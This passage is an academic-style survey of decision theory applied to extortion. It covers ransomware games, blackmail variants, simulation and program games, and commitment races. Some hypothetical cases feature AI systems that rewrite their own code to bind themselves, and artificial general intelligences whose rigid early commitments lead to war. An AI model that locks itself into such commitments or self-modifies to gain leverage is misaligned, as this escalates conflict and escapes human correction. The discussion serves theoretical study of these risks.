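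Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, recount the economist Thomas Schelling's two conditions for a useful commitment. The player must be unable to reverse it, and the rival must reliably learn of it. A good predictor satisfies the second condition, because she can read a policy that nobody has announced. But she doesn't make the policy irreversible, so the company can still choose to pay after the attack.

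A defender of FDT can answer that the first condition is unnecessary against a good enough predictor, who also foresees any change of mind. If a company intends to refuse but would relent after an attack, the attacker will treat it as one that pays. To be treated as a company that refuses, it has to actually refuse. When the company considers after an attack whether to pay, it is considering a question the attacker has already answered by modelling it.

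*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a written exchange published by MIRI, the institute where FDT originated, extends this argument. An anonymous correspondent suspects that game theorists would get the right answers once someone had specified the problems properly. Nate Soares replies that people disagree about what counts as a "best response", because that depends on what the agent thinks would follow from each option.

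Soares and the correspondent discuss Death in Damascus, a problem in which Death predicts whether a person will be in Damascus or Aleppo and waits for her there. She is in Damascus and can flee to Aleppo at some cost. Under CDT, she should stay if she expects to leave, and leave if she expects to stay, provided the journey is cheap enough. The correspondent concludes that the problem violates game theory's usual assumption that players have correct beliefs and act on them. Soares answers that it does so only if one defines the best response as CDT does. Under FDT, she reasons that Death will find her in whichever city she chooses, so her best response is to stay and avoid the journey.

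Soares also argues that when game theorists assume players know one another to be rational, they are in effect assuming that everyone follows CDT. Two players who know that they both follow FDT would cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, whereas in standard game theory both defect. The same argument applies to subgame perfection. Paying is the company's best plan "from this point onward" only if the company treats the attack as fixed while comparing its options, and a defender of FDT rejects that way of comparing them.

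In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014), Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy build a theory of games on a similar idea. Each player assumes that earlier players foresaw their move and would have foreseen a different move if they had chosen one. The paper calls this "Stackelberg competition with the past". In one example, Peter can end the game with 0 for each player or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or betray him, which gives her 2 and him −1. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, Mary would betray Peter, so he ends the game. If Mary assumes that he would have foreseen a betrayal and not trusted her, she cooperates and both get 1.

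Fourny and colleagues prove that their equilibrium exists and is unique in finite games where players see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between outcomes. They also prove that no other outcome is better for both players. The outcome in which the company pays also meets that standard, because the company can do better only if the attacker does worse, so the proof does not show that the company should refuse. Their equilibrium also makes no assumptions about points in the game that the players never reach, whereas a refusal policy deters attackers because of what the company would do at such a point.

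Critics of FDT can reply that being predicted accurately does not make an agent a Stackelberg leader. An attacker can forecast a company that follows CDT as accurately as one that follows FDT, and he attacks the CDT company because he knows it will pay. A stable disposition to refuse is what deters him, and the critics already grant that a disposition can be useful without being rational. A Stackelberg leader's choice comes first and causes the follower's response, so even a CDT agent would make it. A company that refuses after an attack, by contrast, has to treat its present choice as determining a forecast the attacker has already made. This requires subjunctive dependence, which the critics dispute here for the same reasons as in Newcomb's problem.

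### Games with simulated players

Some game theorists have made the forecast part of the game. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other, learn exactly what the other will do, and play a best response.

In their main example, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000 of savings. If the AI is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it is not, the company takes $150,000, including all her savings. Without simulation, she expects the company to cheat and declines. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is a better equilibrium in which she simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly, while the company cheats 7% of the time. On average, she then gains $16,250 and the company $25,000. The company benefits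 from being easy to predict, much as the hitchhiker would.

Their general results show when the simulated player becomes the leader. Let c be the cost of simulating. If c is negative, so that the simulator is paid to look, she always simulates and the other player is in effect a Stackelberg leader. If c is zero or more, every Nash equilibrium of the original game in which both players follow a single strategy for certain remains an equilibrium, with nobody simulating. More generally, an equilibrium of the original game survives exactly when c is at least the value of the information that simulating would provide:

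V = Σ q(b) × max u(a, b) − max Σ q(b) × u(a, b)

Here q(b) is the probability that the simulated player does b, u(a, b) is the simulator's payoff from doing a in response, and each maximum is over a. The first term is her expected payoff if she learns b before choosing, and the second is her expected payoff if she does not. If the other player's strategy is certain, she learns nothing by simulating and V is zero.

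In the ransomware game, therefore, both equilibria remain unless someone pays the attacker to simulate companies. If every company pays the ransom, he has no reason to spend money on simulating one. If he attacks without simulating, a company that switches to refusing loses $10,000 and deters nobody. Frequent simulation may not help the company either. If simulating costs $10, there is an equilibrium in which the company refuses 20% of the time, while the attacker simulates it 99% of the time and attacks blindly the other 1%. Knowing the company's policy raises his expected gain from $70 to $80, before the cost of simulating, so he gains exactly as much as he spends. The company loses $100 on average, the same as if it always paid.

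Leaders face a similar problem when followers observe them imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the observation removes the advantage of moving first. A follower who is already certain of the leader's move will dismiss any contrary signal as an error, so the leader can switch to a more tempting move without changing the follower's response. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this holds only if neither player randomizes. If the leader occasionally makes the other move, the follower has reason to heed the signal, and the result stays close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small.

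Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on economics students, who played five rounds against different opponents. With a 1% chance of a wrong signal, the number of leaders who chose the committing move rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. With a 10% chance it rose from 7 to 14. People seem able to keep a leader's advantage despite some noise, at least once they have practised. A cost of observing the leader may be a more serious problem. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games, a small cost gives both players the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower could not see the leader's move.

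Other models make both players transparent to each other. In a program game, which Moshe Tennenholtz developed in 2004 from earlier ideas, each player submits a program that reads the other's code and then acts. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives the example of CliqueBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two players who submit CliqueBot cooperate, and neither would gain by submitting a different program. But a trivial difference in the code would make both defect. A more robust program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. Two such programs may simulate each other several layers deep, but the chain eventually ends when one of the simulated programs cooperates outright.

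Transparency makes cooperation possible in these games but doesn't guarantee it. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), program equilibria can produce any outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone. In the ransomware game, the company can limit its loss to $100 by paying and the attacker can secure $0 by staying away, so both of the original equilibria qualify. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) also notes that players can submit programs that ignore the opponent to reproduce any equilibrium in which each player takes a single action for certain. One program would always attack and the other would always pay.

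*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses a weaker assumption to explain why people cooperate in experiments. A translucent player believes that if he switches strategy, others may notice and respond. For example, someone who decides to defect in a prisoner's dilemma may fear that his partner will sense his guilt. A translucent company has a reason to keep a refusal policy before an attack, because the attacker might notice if the company abandoned it. After the attack, noticing the change can no longer affect whether he attacks.

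An agent that leads in these models does so through commitment, because a player cannot edit its submitted program once the game starts. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulated player cannot behave differently in the simulation and in reality, though they acknowledge that someone could supply fake code or change the code after sharing it. The models show what an agent gains if others read the policy it will carry out, but not why an agent who is free to reconsider should carry it out.

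### How far Bomb resembles the game

The predictor in the Bomb problem from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* has been dead for a long time, and MacAskill gives her no interests. Her death doesn't change the structure of the game, since the ransomware attacker has also already moved when the company chooses. But a real company might refuse to pay to deter the next attacker or avoid financing crime. The agent in Bomb is alone in the universe and has no such reasons, so intuitions about ransomware may not carry over to Bomb.

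The game also depends on the loss that the essay adds for an attacker whose target refuses to pay. Without that loss, he would be indifferent between attacking a company that would refuse and leaving it alone. If he attacked anyway, even a Stackelberg leader's best policy would be to pay. MacAskill's predictor needs no such incentive, because the problem stipulates that she plants a bomb only for people she expects to take Right.

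One could give the predictor preferences that fit this rule, but the agent would still face the same boxes, error rate and rule. Those preferences are irrelevant if taking Left is rational whatever the predictor wants. If it is rational only when the predictor stands to lose from a refusal, the agent in the original problem lacks that reason to take Left. Redescribing Bomb as a game may make the choice of Left feel more familiar, but it gives someone who thought the choice irrational no new reason to change her mind.

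In one respect, Bomb is more favourable to the policy of taking Left than the ransomware game is to refusal. Kovařík and colleagues observe that predictors in the literature on Newcomb's problem are generally not strategic, because they always simulate the agent and respond to what they find. A strategic attacker may decide that simulating the company is too expensive, or may be so sure that companies pay that he ignores evidence to the contrary. Refusing is then a serious mistake, even if he could have predicted it. The agent in Bomb does not face this risk, because the problem guarantees that the predictor made a forecast and acted on it.

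## Refusing threats made only to those predicted to pay

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case of extortion they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the agent, and has written a program that would publish it on the internet, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the agent can stop it, by wiring him $1,000 within 24 hours. The program sends her a letter explaining this. The blackmailer is a perfect predictor, and he runs the program if and only if he predicts that she would pay on receiving the letter.

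An agent who follows CDT pays if the letter arrives, because the program is already running and $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. An agent who follows EDT also pays, because she already knows from the letter that the program is running, so her choice can't be evidence about that. As with the transparent boxes, both would gladly have committed beforehand to doing the opposite.

An agent who follows FDT refuses. If her decision procedure returns "pay" when she gets the letter, the blackmailer foresees this and runs the program, and she loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", he foresees that and doesn't run it, so she loses nothing.

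With a perfect predictor, an agent who would refuse never receives the letter, so Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the agents who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an agent following FDT still refuses, even though she knows on reading the letter that the blackmailer has made a mistake. They add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, which must be a slip for 0.11%, because refusing costs only $110 on average at 0.011% but $1,100 at 0.11%.

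Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this reasoning is unusual because FDT evaluates an act by looking at situations in which nobody performs it. The case for refusing rests on a scenario in which no letter comes, so the agent there has nothing to refuse. He recommends that FDT's supporters talk only about what would happen if FDT recommended refusing, rather than what would happen if the agent refused. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a CDT agent also imagines something impossible when she thinks of outwitting a predictor she knows to be perfect.

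### Paying $1 to avoid ruin

Refusing looks much worse in Schwarz's own case, Blackmail. A man has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public, and he can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Schwarz thinks the man should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed, but Schwarz objects that this man is already being blackmailed, so not being blackmailed "isn't on the table".

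He specifies that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so someone who follows FDT might still receive the threat. He also specifies that the victim is rationally certain he will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't discourage future blackmailers. MacAskill likewise ruled out future benefits in Bomb by making the agent the last person in the universe.

A LessWrong user called dxu replied that the victim might exist only in the blackmailer's reasoning, an argument like the one about simulation in Bomb. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

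In 2022 another commenter made a more damaging objection, that FDT does not always forbid paying the $1. If the blackmailer sometimes threatens people whatever they would do, an agent following FDT pays any demand below a threshold, which can be calculated from how fallible the blackmailer is. Schwarz agreed, but replied that FDT could still recommend refusing if the blackmailer were reliable enough.

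### How accurate the extortionist must be

Both of them are right, and a calculation like the one for Bomb shows where the boundary lies. Suppose that an extortionist threatens agents who would pay with probability q, and agents who would refuse with probability e. Paying costs c and the harm he threatens costs h. He always carries out the threat if the agent refuses and never does so if she pays. By the prior, the average costs are

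Cost(pay) = q × c

Cost(refuse) = e × h

Refusing is the better policy when e × h is less than q × c, which is the same as

e / q < c / h

The left side is how often refusers face the threat compared with payers, and the right side is the demand as a fraction of the harm.

| Case | Demand | Harm | Refusing is better if e / q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz's Blackmail, valuing ruin at $1,000,000 | $1 | $1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
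| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A large demand suggested by the 2022 commenter | $99,000 | $100,000 | 99 in 100 |

UDT and FDT therefore forbid paying only when the extortionist's predictions are accurate enough given the size of the demand. Suppose that Schwarz's blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and mistakes one refuser in 1,000 for a payer. Refusing then costs $1,000 on average and paying costs $1, even though most people would call him extremely reliable. An agent following FDT therefore pays him, as would one following CDT or EDT.

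If the blackmailer makes this mistake only once in a billion cases, refusing costs a tenth of a cent on average. An agent following FDT therefore refuses, and when the mistake does occur, she accepts ruin to save $1. Schwarz's objection holds for this blackmailer. But someone who imagines a clever human blackmailer and feels sure that the victim should pay does not disagree with FDT.

As with the predictor who looks only at passports, the extortionist's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether refusing prevents threats. If 99% of people would pay and he threatens everybody, his implicit forecast that everybody will pay is right 99% of the time, but e and q are equal, so refusing does not prevent any threats.

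His errors weaken the case for refusing much more when he threatens people who would refuse than when he overlooks people who would pay. If he overlooks half of the people who would pay, q falls to 0.5, and in mechanical blackmail the highest acceptable value of e falls only from 0.1% to 0.05%. If he threatens just 1% of the people who would refuse, refusing costs $10,000 on average and is much worse than paying.

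### When a threat is worth making

The extortionist has a calculation of his own. Suppose that he gains c if the agent pays and loses k if she refuses, perhaps because carrying out the threat exposes him. If p is the probability that she pays, his average result from making the threat is

p × c − (1 − p) × k

This is positive only if p exceeds k / (c + k). In mechanical blackmail, where he stands to gain $1,000 and lose $1,000,000, p must be above about 99.9%.

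As in the ransomware game, the agent can deter the blackmailer without refusing every time. She only has to refuse with a probability above c / (c + k), which is about 0.1% in mechanical blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares compare only paying and refusing, but under four assumptions their figures also allow a calculation for an agent who randomizes between the two.

1. The blackmailer is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about his average result in dollars.
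2. He can read the agent's probability of refusing.
3. He can't foresee how any particular draw will come out.
4. The agent does whatever the draw tells her to do.

| Agent refuses | Blackmailer's average result from a threat | Agent's average loss if he threatens her anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Never | +$1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.2% of the time | −$1,002 | $2,998 |
| 1% of the time | −$9,010 | $10,990 |
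| Always | −$1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Refusing 0.2% of the time is enough to deter the extortioner, and it costs much less than always refusing if he sometimes threatens the agent by mistake. If he does so 0.09% of the time, this policy costs about $2.70 on average, compared with $900 for always refusing and $1,000 for always paying. The best policy by the prior may therefore be to pay nearly every time the letter arrives.

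Occasional refusal is also worthwhile against less accurate blackmailers. Let e now be the probability that he mistakenly threatens an agent with the mixed policy. If she refuses just often enough to deter him, her policy is better than always paying when

e / q < (c + k) / (h + k)

In mechanical blackmail, the right side is about one-half. By contrast, always refusing is better than always paying only if e / q is below 1 in 1,000. Refusing 0.2% of the time leaves some margin and lowers the limit on e / q to about one-third.

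The margin matters because the blackmailer has to estimate a very small probability. If he mistakes a 0.2% chance of refusal for 0.05%, he expects to gain about $500 and runs the program. An agent who refuses 1% of the time is safer from such mistakes but loses more when one happens. If the blackmailer can foresee the random draw itself, he runs the program only when the draw will lead her to pay. Randomising then saves her almost nothing, and only a policy of always refusing deters him.

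The same method would often work in Schwarz's Blackmail, though Schwarz does not say what the blackmailer would lose if the victim refused. If exposing the secret would cost the blackmailer $1,000, a victim who refuses 0.2% of the time deters him from demanding $1. If he makes the threat anyway, the victim loses about $2,001 on average, so the mixed policy is better than always paying if e / q is below about 1 in 2,000. Always refusing is better than always paying only if e / q is below 1 in 1,000,000. But if the blackmailer would lose nothing, even a small chance of payment makes the threat worthwhile.

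Randomising makes the bad outcome rarer but doesn't remove the dispute. About one time in 500, an agent who has received the threat must follow the draw and lose $1,000,000 when she could pay $1,000. Guaranteed Payoffs still requires her to pay in that case. An agent following CDT or EDT would ignore the draw at that point, so a blackmailer who foresaw this would not be deterred by it.

### Larger demands and earlier copies

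The demand is a much larger share of the harm in counterfactual blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein published before the mechanical version. The victim is an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code and can predict it perfectly has written a virus that will crash the market, costing him and the system at least $150 million each. After he deploys the virus, the system has a day to stop it by wiring him $100 million.

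Refusing is the better policy here as long as e / q is below two-thirds, so the system should refuse even if the researcher makes frequent mistakes. Deterring him by occasional refusal is harder than in mechanical blackmail. If he were risk-neutral, he would go ahead whenever the chance of payment was above 60%, and the system would have to refuse more than 40% of the time. But Soares and Fallenstein make him "very risk averse", and he deploys the virus only when he is quite sure of being paid, so a lower rate of refusal would be enough.

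In *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, Pruss (2015) retells the case with two people and considers how the victim could keep himself from abandoning his policy of refusing once the threat arrives. Pruss imagines an agent who can lower his own utility for an outcome but can never raise it again. Such an agent might build a robot that painfully shocks him if he gives in.

In mechanical blackmail, a penalty for paying equivalent to more than $999,000 would make refusal the smaller loss. The agent could still induce himself to pay by making refusal even worse, but he has no reason to, because he would then lose the $1,000 and suffer the penalty as well.

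Committing to refuse helps only if the commitment is made early enough to influence the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with retro blackmail, in which the researcher obtains the system's original source code before the system has a chance to rewrite itself. He predicts from that code whether the system will rewrite itself to refuse, and he deploys the virus only if he expects the system to pay.

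A system that follows CDT reasons that nothing it does now can change the code he is studying. If he concludes from that code that the system will bind itself to refuse, he will make no threat, whatever the system actually does. If he concludes that it will not, he will deploy the virus, and the system will lose $150 million if it has bound itself and $100 million if it has not. It therefore leaves itself unchanged. If it is certain that he will deploy the virus, it would pay $49 million to prevent the change.

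Choosing a whole policy instead of an act does not fully solve this problem. Soares and Fallenstein note that a version of CDT that selects policies would refuse in counterfactual blackmail but pay in retro blackmail, because it still treats the researcher's analysis as independent of its choice. A UDT agent treats the analysis and its own decision as results of the same algorithm. It expects the researcher to foresee its decision, so it commits to refusing, and the researcher does not threaten it. This argument depends on the disputed claim that an agent can treat an earlier forecast as following from its present choice.

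### XOR blackmail

Refusing is also the better policy in a case called XOR blackmail, but for a different reason. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The letter says that he has sent it if and only if exactly one of two statements is true:

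1. She has no termites and will pay.
2. She has termites and will not pay.

In logic, "XOR" means "one or the other but not both". In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail" because people don't normally use it for a case like this. The predictor did not put the termites there and makes no threat.

If the predictor is infallible, there are four possible results.

| | House has termites | House has no termites |
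|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Policy of refusing | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives.

Cost(pay) = t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000

Cost(refuse) = t × $1,000,000

A policy of refusing doesn't change the owner's chance of having termites, and it saves $1,000 whenever the house has none. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, an investor has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a company scandal, and the predictor asks for $100 million. A policy of paying then costs $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for a policy of refusing.

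An agent following EDT nevertheless pays once she has read the letter. If she pays, she can be certain that she has no termites, so she expects to lose $1,000. If she refuses, she can be certain that she has them, so she expects to lose $1,000,000. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that defends FDT, calls this correlation spurious, because termites are equally common among people who would pay and people who wouldn't. It grants that some readers may still feel tempted to pay.

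Paying is tempting because, among people who receive the letter, nobody who pays has termites and everybody who refuses does. The predictor produces this pattern by choosing whom to write to. If half of all houses have termites, then out of 1,000 owners who would pay, 500 have termites and receive no letter, and the other 500 receive one and pay $1,000 each. Out of 1,000 owners who would refuse, 500 also have termites, but none of them pays.

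Some defenders of EDT argue that an agent who knows her own inclinations already knows whatever she could learn from her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that self-knowledge does not help here, because an owner who is almost certain that she will pay still sees refusing as a sign of termites, and so she pays.

An agent following UDT chooses her policy using her prior probabilities, without conditioning on having received the letter. From that standpoint, her choice of policy is no evidence about whether she has termites, so she refuses to pay, even though Dai's version of UDT treats her output as evidence much as EDT does.

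CDT and FDT also recommend refusing, but their followers would disagree about what paying would have done. Suppose a woman with termites gets the letter and refuses to pay. If she follows CDT, she thinks paying would have lost her another $1,000 and made a perfect predictor wrong. If she follows FDT, she thinks the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not sent the letter. Either way, she doesn't think paying would have removed the termites.

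The philosopher David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news", meaning that its followers act to get good news instead of to cause good results. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think XOR blackmail supports this charge, but they offer a case that needs no unusual predictor. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% after heads, and green otherwise. If he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red. He forgets each round after it ends, and he is certain he would make the same decision each time he saw red.

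If John's policy is not to pay, seeing the red light makes him 90% confident that he faces torture. If his policy is to pay, he might have rigged the light himself, so he is between 50% and 90% confident. Under EDT he therefore pays, although this only makes the light less informative. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the argument depends on a disputed view about evidence and memory loss, and that on a rival view the red light would not support their calculation. XOR blackmail avoids this complication but requires a predictor who can foresee the owner's response.

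The accuracy of the predictor also matters differently in XOR blackmail and mechanical blackmail. Suppose that half of all houses have termites and that the letter-writer forecasts the owner's response correctly with probability R. After reading a letter, an owner who follows EDT puts the chance of termites at 1 − R if she pays and R if she refuses. She pays whenever R is above 0.5005, the same threshold at which she would take one box in Newcomb's problem. But a policy of paying costs her $1,000 whenever a letter comes and never reduces the chance of termites, so refusing is better, judged by the probabilities before any letter arrives, however accurate the letter-writer is.

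| | Mechanical blackmail | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pay | Refuse |
| EDT | Pay | Pay, if the predictor is accurate enough |
| UDT and FDT | Refuse, if the predictor is accurate enough | Refuse, however accurate the predictor is |

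## Extortionists who commit first or ignore a refusal policy

A refusal policy prevents threats only if the extortionist forecasts how his target will respond and leaves refusers alone. Some extortionists make no such forecast. A ransomware gang, for example, may attack every company it can reach and learn which ones pay only after encrypting their data. A company that refuses then suffers the full harm of every attack instead of losing only the ransom. If the ransom is smaller than the harm, UDT and FDT recommend paying, as CDT and EDT do.

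### Extortionists who threaten everyone

The gang still needs enough companies to pay. In the ransomware game, it gains $100 from each company that pays and loses $50 on each one that refuses. Refusing costs a company $10,000. If the gang can't tell which companies will pay, attacking all of them is profitable only if more than a third do.

Suppose he attacks 1,000 companies and 900 of them pay. He gains $90,000 from the payers and loses $5,000 on the refusers. If one of the payers switches to refusing, his profit falls by $150, while that company loses an extra $9,900. He keeps attacking, because his attacks stay profitable until 567 of the 900 have switched.

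A company that follows CDT doesn't switch, because its choice has no effect on the others. A company that follows UDT or FDT also considers how many others will reach the same decision by the same reasoning. If 567 payers reason alike and the attacker knows it, their refusal ends the attacks. If only 500 do, the attacks remain profitable, and each of the 500 loses $10,000 instead of $100. The same theory can therefore recommend refusing in one industry and paying in another, and few real companies could tell which kind they were in.

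*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale), describes resistance to extortion as a public good. When refusals make attacks unprofitable, companies that would have paid benefit too, so each company has a reason to let others do the refusing. The essay predicts that the most vulnerable will contribute the most because they have the most to gain.

The essay also gives three rough conditions for extortion to work well. The extortionist must be able to gain much more than he could lose. The target must have little to gain by resisting successfully, compared with what the target would lose if the threat were carried out. And carrying out the threat must hurt the target much more than it hurts the extortionist. In the essay's example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to use.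 She demands $1,000. Because she could gain twice what she could lose, the threat is worth making if Bob is more than one-third likely to pay.

Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500, and she profits on average only if he is more than 71% likely to pay. The essay suggests that such retaliation, including prosecution, may be a main reason why extortion is fairly rare. But Bob recovers no money by pressing his button, so it deters Alice only if she believes he would accept a further loss.

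### When both sides choose a policy

An extortionist can also choose whether his threats depend on his predictions. Suppose he and his target each choose a policy, with the same payoffs as in the ransomware game. He can threaten her regardless of what he predicts, or only if he predicts that she would pay. Each pair lists the target's payoff first.

| | Target always refuses | Target pays |
|---|---|---|
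| Extortionist threatens regardless | −$10,000, −$50 | −$100, +$100 |
| Extortionist threatens only predicted payers | $0, $0 | −$100, +$100 |

Both do worst when both are firm. If the target commits to refusing and the extortionist learns of this in time, he does best to leave her alone. If he commits to threatening regardless and she learns of it in time, she does best to pay. Each therefore wants to be the Stackelberg leader, the player who commits first, because leading is worth $100 more than following to either of them.

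Threatening regardless of the target's policy never helps the extortionist if that policy is already fixed. He gets the same $100 from a payer either way, and he loses $50 by threatening a refuser he could have left alone. It benefits him only if the target foresees it and decides to pay. Likewise, refusing after an attack costs the target $9,900 and benefits her only if he foresaw it. An extortionist who follows FDT could therefore defend an unprofitable threat with the same argument his target uses to defend refusing.

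Expected utility under the prior does not determine who leads. Let L be the probability the target assigns to the extortionist threatening her whatever her policy. Since the demand is 1% of the harm, she does better by refusing if L is below 1%. Let m be the probability the extortionist assigns to her refusing whatever his policy. Otherwise, he expects her to adapt to him, paying if he threatens regardless of her policy and refusing if he does not.

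Threatening only predicted payers would then gain him nothing, so he threatens regardless if m is below two-thirds, the same limit as in the ransomware game. If L is 0.5% and m is 50%, she expects to lose $50 by refusing and $100 by paying, while he expects to gain $25 by threatening regardless. Each therefore maximises expected utility under their own prior by choosing the firm policy, and as a result she loses $10,000 and he loses $50.

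The target might refuse extortionists who respond to forecasts and pay those who don't. This works if the second group is fixed, as with malware that spreads automatically and can't be recalled. But if extortionists can choose to ignore forecasts, this policy gives them a reason to do so, and she ends up paying every time. L should therefore count only the extortionists who would threaten her even if she always refused people like them. Besides knowing that an extortionist ignores her policy, she has to know whether he does so because he expected such extortionists to be paid.

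In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski calls UDT optimal for single-player games but adds that this "doesn't address multi-player games". So his claim doesn't cover the extortion game, which has two players. The problem doesn't specify the probability of a threat, which depends on what the extortionist expects of the target, and that depends on what he thinks she expects of him. Her prior must already account for these expectations before she can use it to evaluate a policy.

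Wei Dai has similar doubts about his own theory, UDT. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he calls game theory under UDT generally more confusing than anything CDT agents have to deal with. In one of his puzzles, a population of mostly UDT agents includes a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify, and the agents meet at random in one-off prisoner's dilemmas. If 10% are CDT agents and the prison sentences are those in Schwarz's example, the UDT agents stay silent because they expect most partners to decide as they do. They serve 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 years on average. The CDT agents confess and serve 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 years on average.

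A UDT agent could not do better by confessing, because the other UDT agents would confess too and she would serve five years. She has chosen well by her prior, yet the CDT agents around her do better because of her choice. Dai leaves open what this implies. At the least, the best policy for agents who reason alike need not give them the best results in a mixed population.

Better prediction does not settle who leads either. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents who can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The extortionist could foresee that the target will refuse and make no threat, which seems natural, or he could just as well commit to carrying out his threat, so that she foresees this and pays. The essay finds no obvious solution. When only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor may even have the advantage. If the target can read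 the extortionist perfectly but he can't read her, he can commit and be sure that she knows it, but she can't prove to him that she has committed to anything.

### Commitment races

If leading is so valuable, both sides have a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how this can go wrong among "consequentialists", meaning agents who choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. He calls such agents bullies because they threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters more. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

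Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that works out the other's commitment before making its own is the follower, even if the other agent won't exist for another century. Each agent would like to understand the situation better before it commits, but thinking longer can be a disadvantage because the agent may discover something that gives it a reason to yield.

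*The Commitment Races problem* compares adopting an updateless theory to making many commitments at once. UDT agents learn things, such as what another agent's program will do, by reasoning as well as by observation. One could extend UDT with logical updatelessness, which has agents evaluate policies as if they had not yet done that reasoning. They would then have to decide how much to think before fixing a policy. Dai lists logical updatelessness among the open problems and says it is unclear how to make the most obvious version work.

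In the essay's main example, two artificial general intelligences each resolve, after a little thought, to punish bullies severely. One counts as bullying any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could get. They meet years later and go to war.

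The two standards can differ a good deal. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 barrels of oil, and neither gets any without an agreement. Each barrel is worth the same to either side, but A can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 barrels each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 33⅓ and B 66⅔, so that each gets two-thirds of its maximum. If each side insists on the standard that favours it, they demand 116⅔ barrels between them, and both sincerely believe they are only resisting unfair demands.

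Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may make such commitments without seeing the danger, because the incentive to commit early pushes them to decide before they have thought enough. They may then be less wise than people who study the problem at leisure. He grants that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans, but he expects AI systems to find commitment easier, since they could rewrite their own code, and some of them would be harder to retaliate against. His example of a human who could not commit is a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy but could not bind herself to do it. He is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

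### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to reject unfair demands just often enough to make them less profitable than fair ones. Suppose that a responder in the Ultimatum Game thinks $5 out of $10 is fair and receives an offer of $1. If she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9, the proposer, who keeps $9 when she accepts, averages slightly less than the $5 he would get from a fair split. A proposer who knows her policy has no reason to offer less than $5, and if he does so anyway, they still reach a deal more than half the time. The policy deters him only if he learns of it before committing. If he has already bound himself to offer $1, expecting her to accept anything, they lose the whole $10 about 44% of the time. The two sides may also disagree about what is fair, as A and B do over the oil.

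Another proposal is for each side to commit before studying the other, so that the other's commitments can't influence its own. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online essay from April 2025 about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued for this. Its author soon added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal could keep a small conflict from becoming a disaster when both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly. The proposal would not help the extortionist and target in the table above, since both are firm and neither has looked at the other.

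A third idea is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding. When the delay ends, each party can confirm or withdraw its commitment based on what the others have done. The parties would need a way to enforce the delay on everyone, and they might start a new race to commit to how they will behave when it ends.

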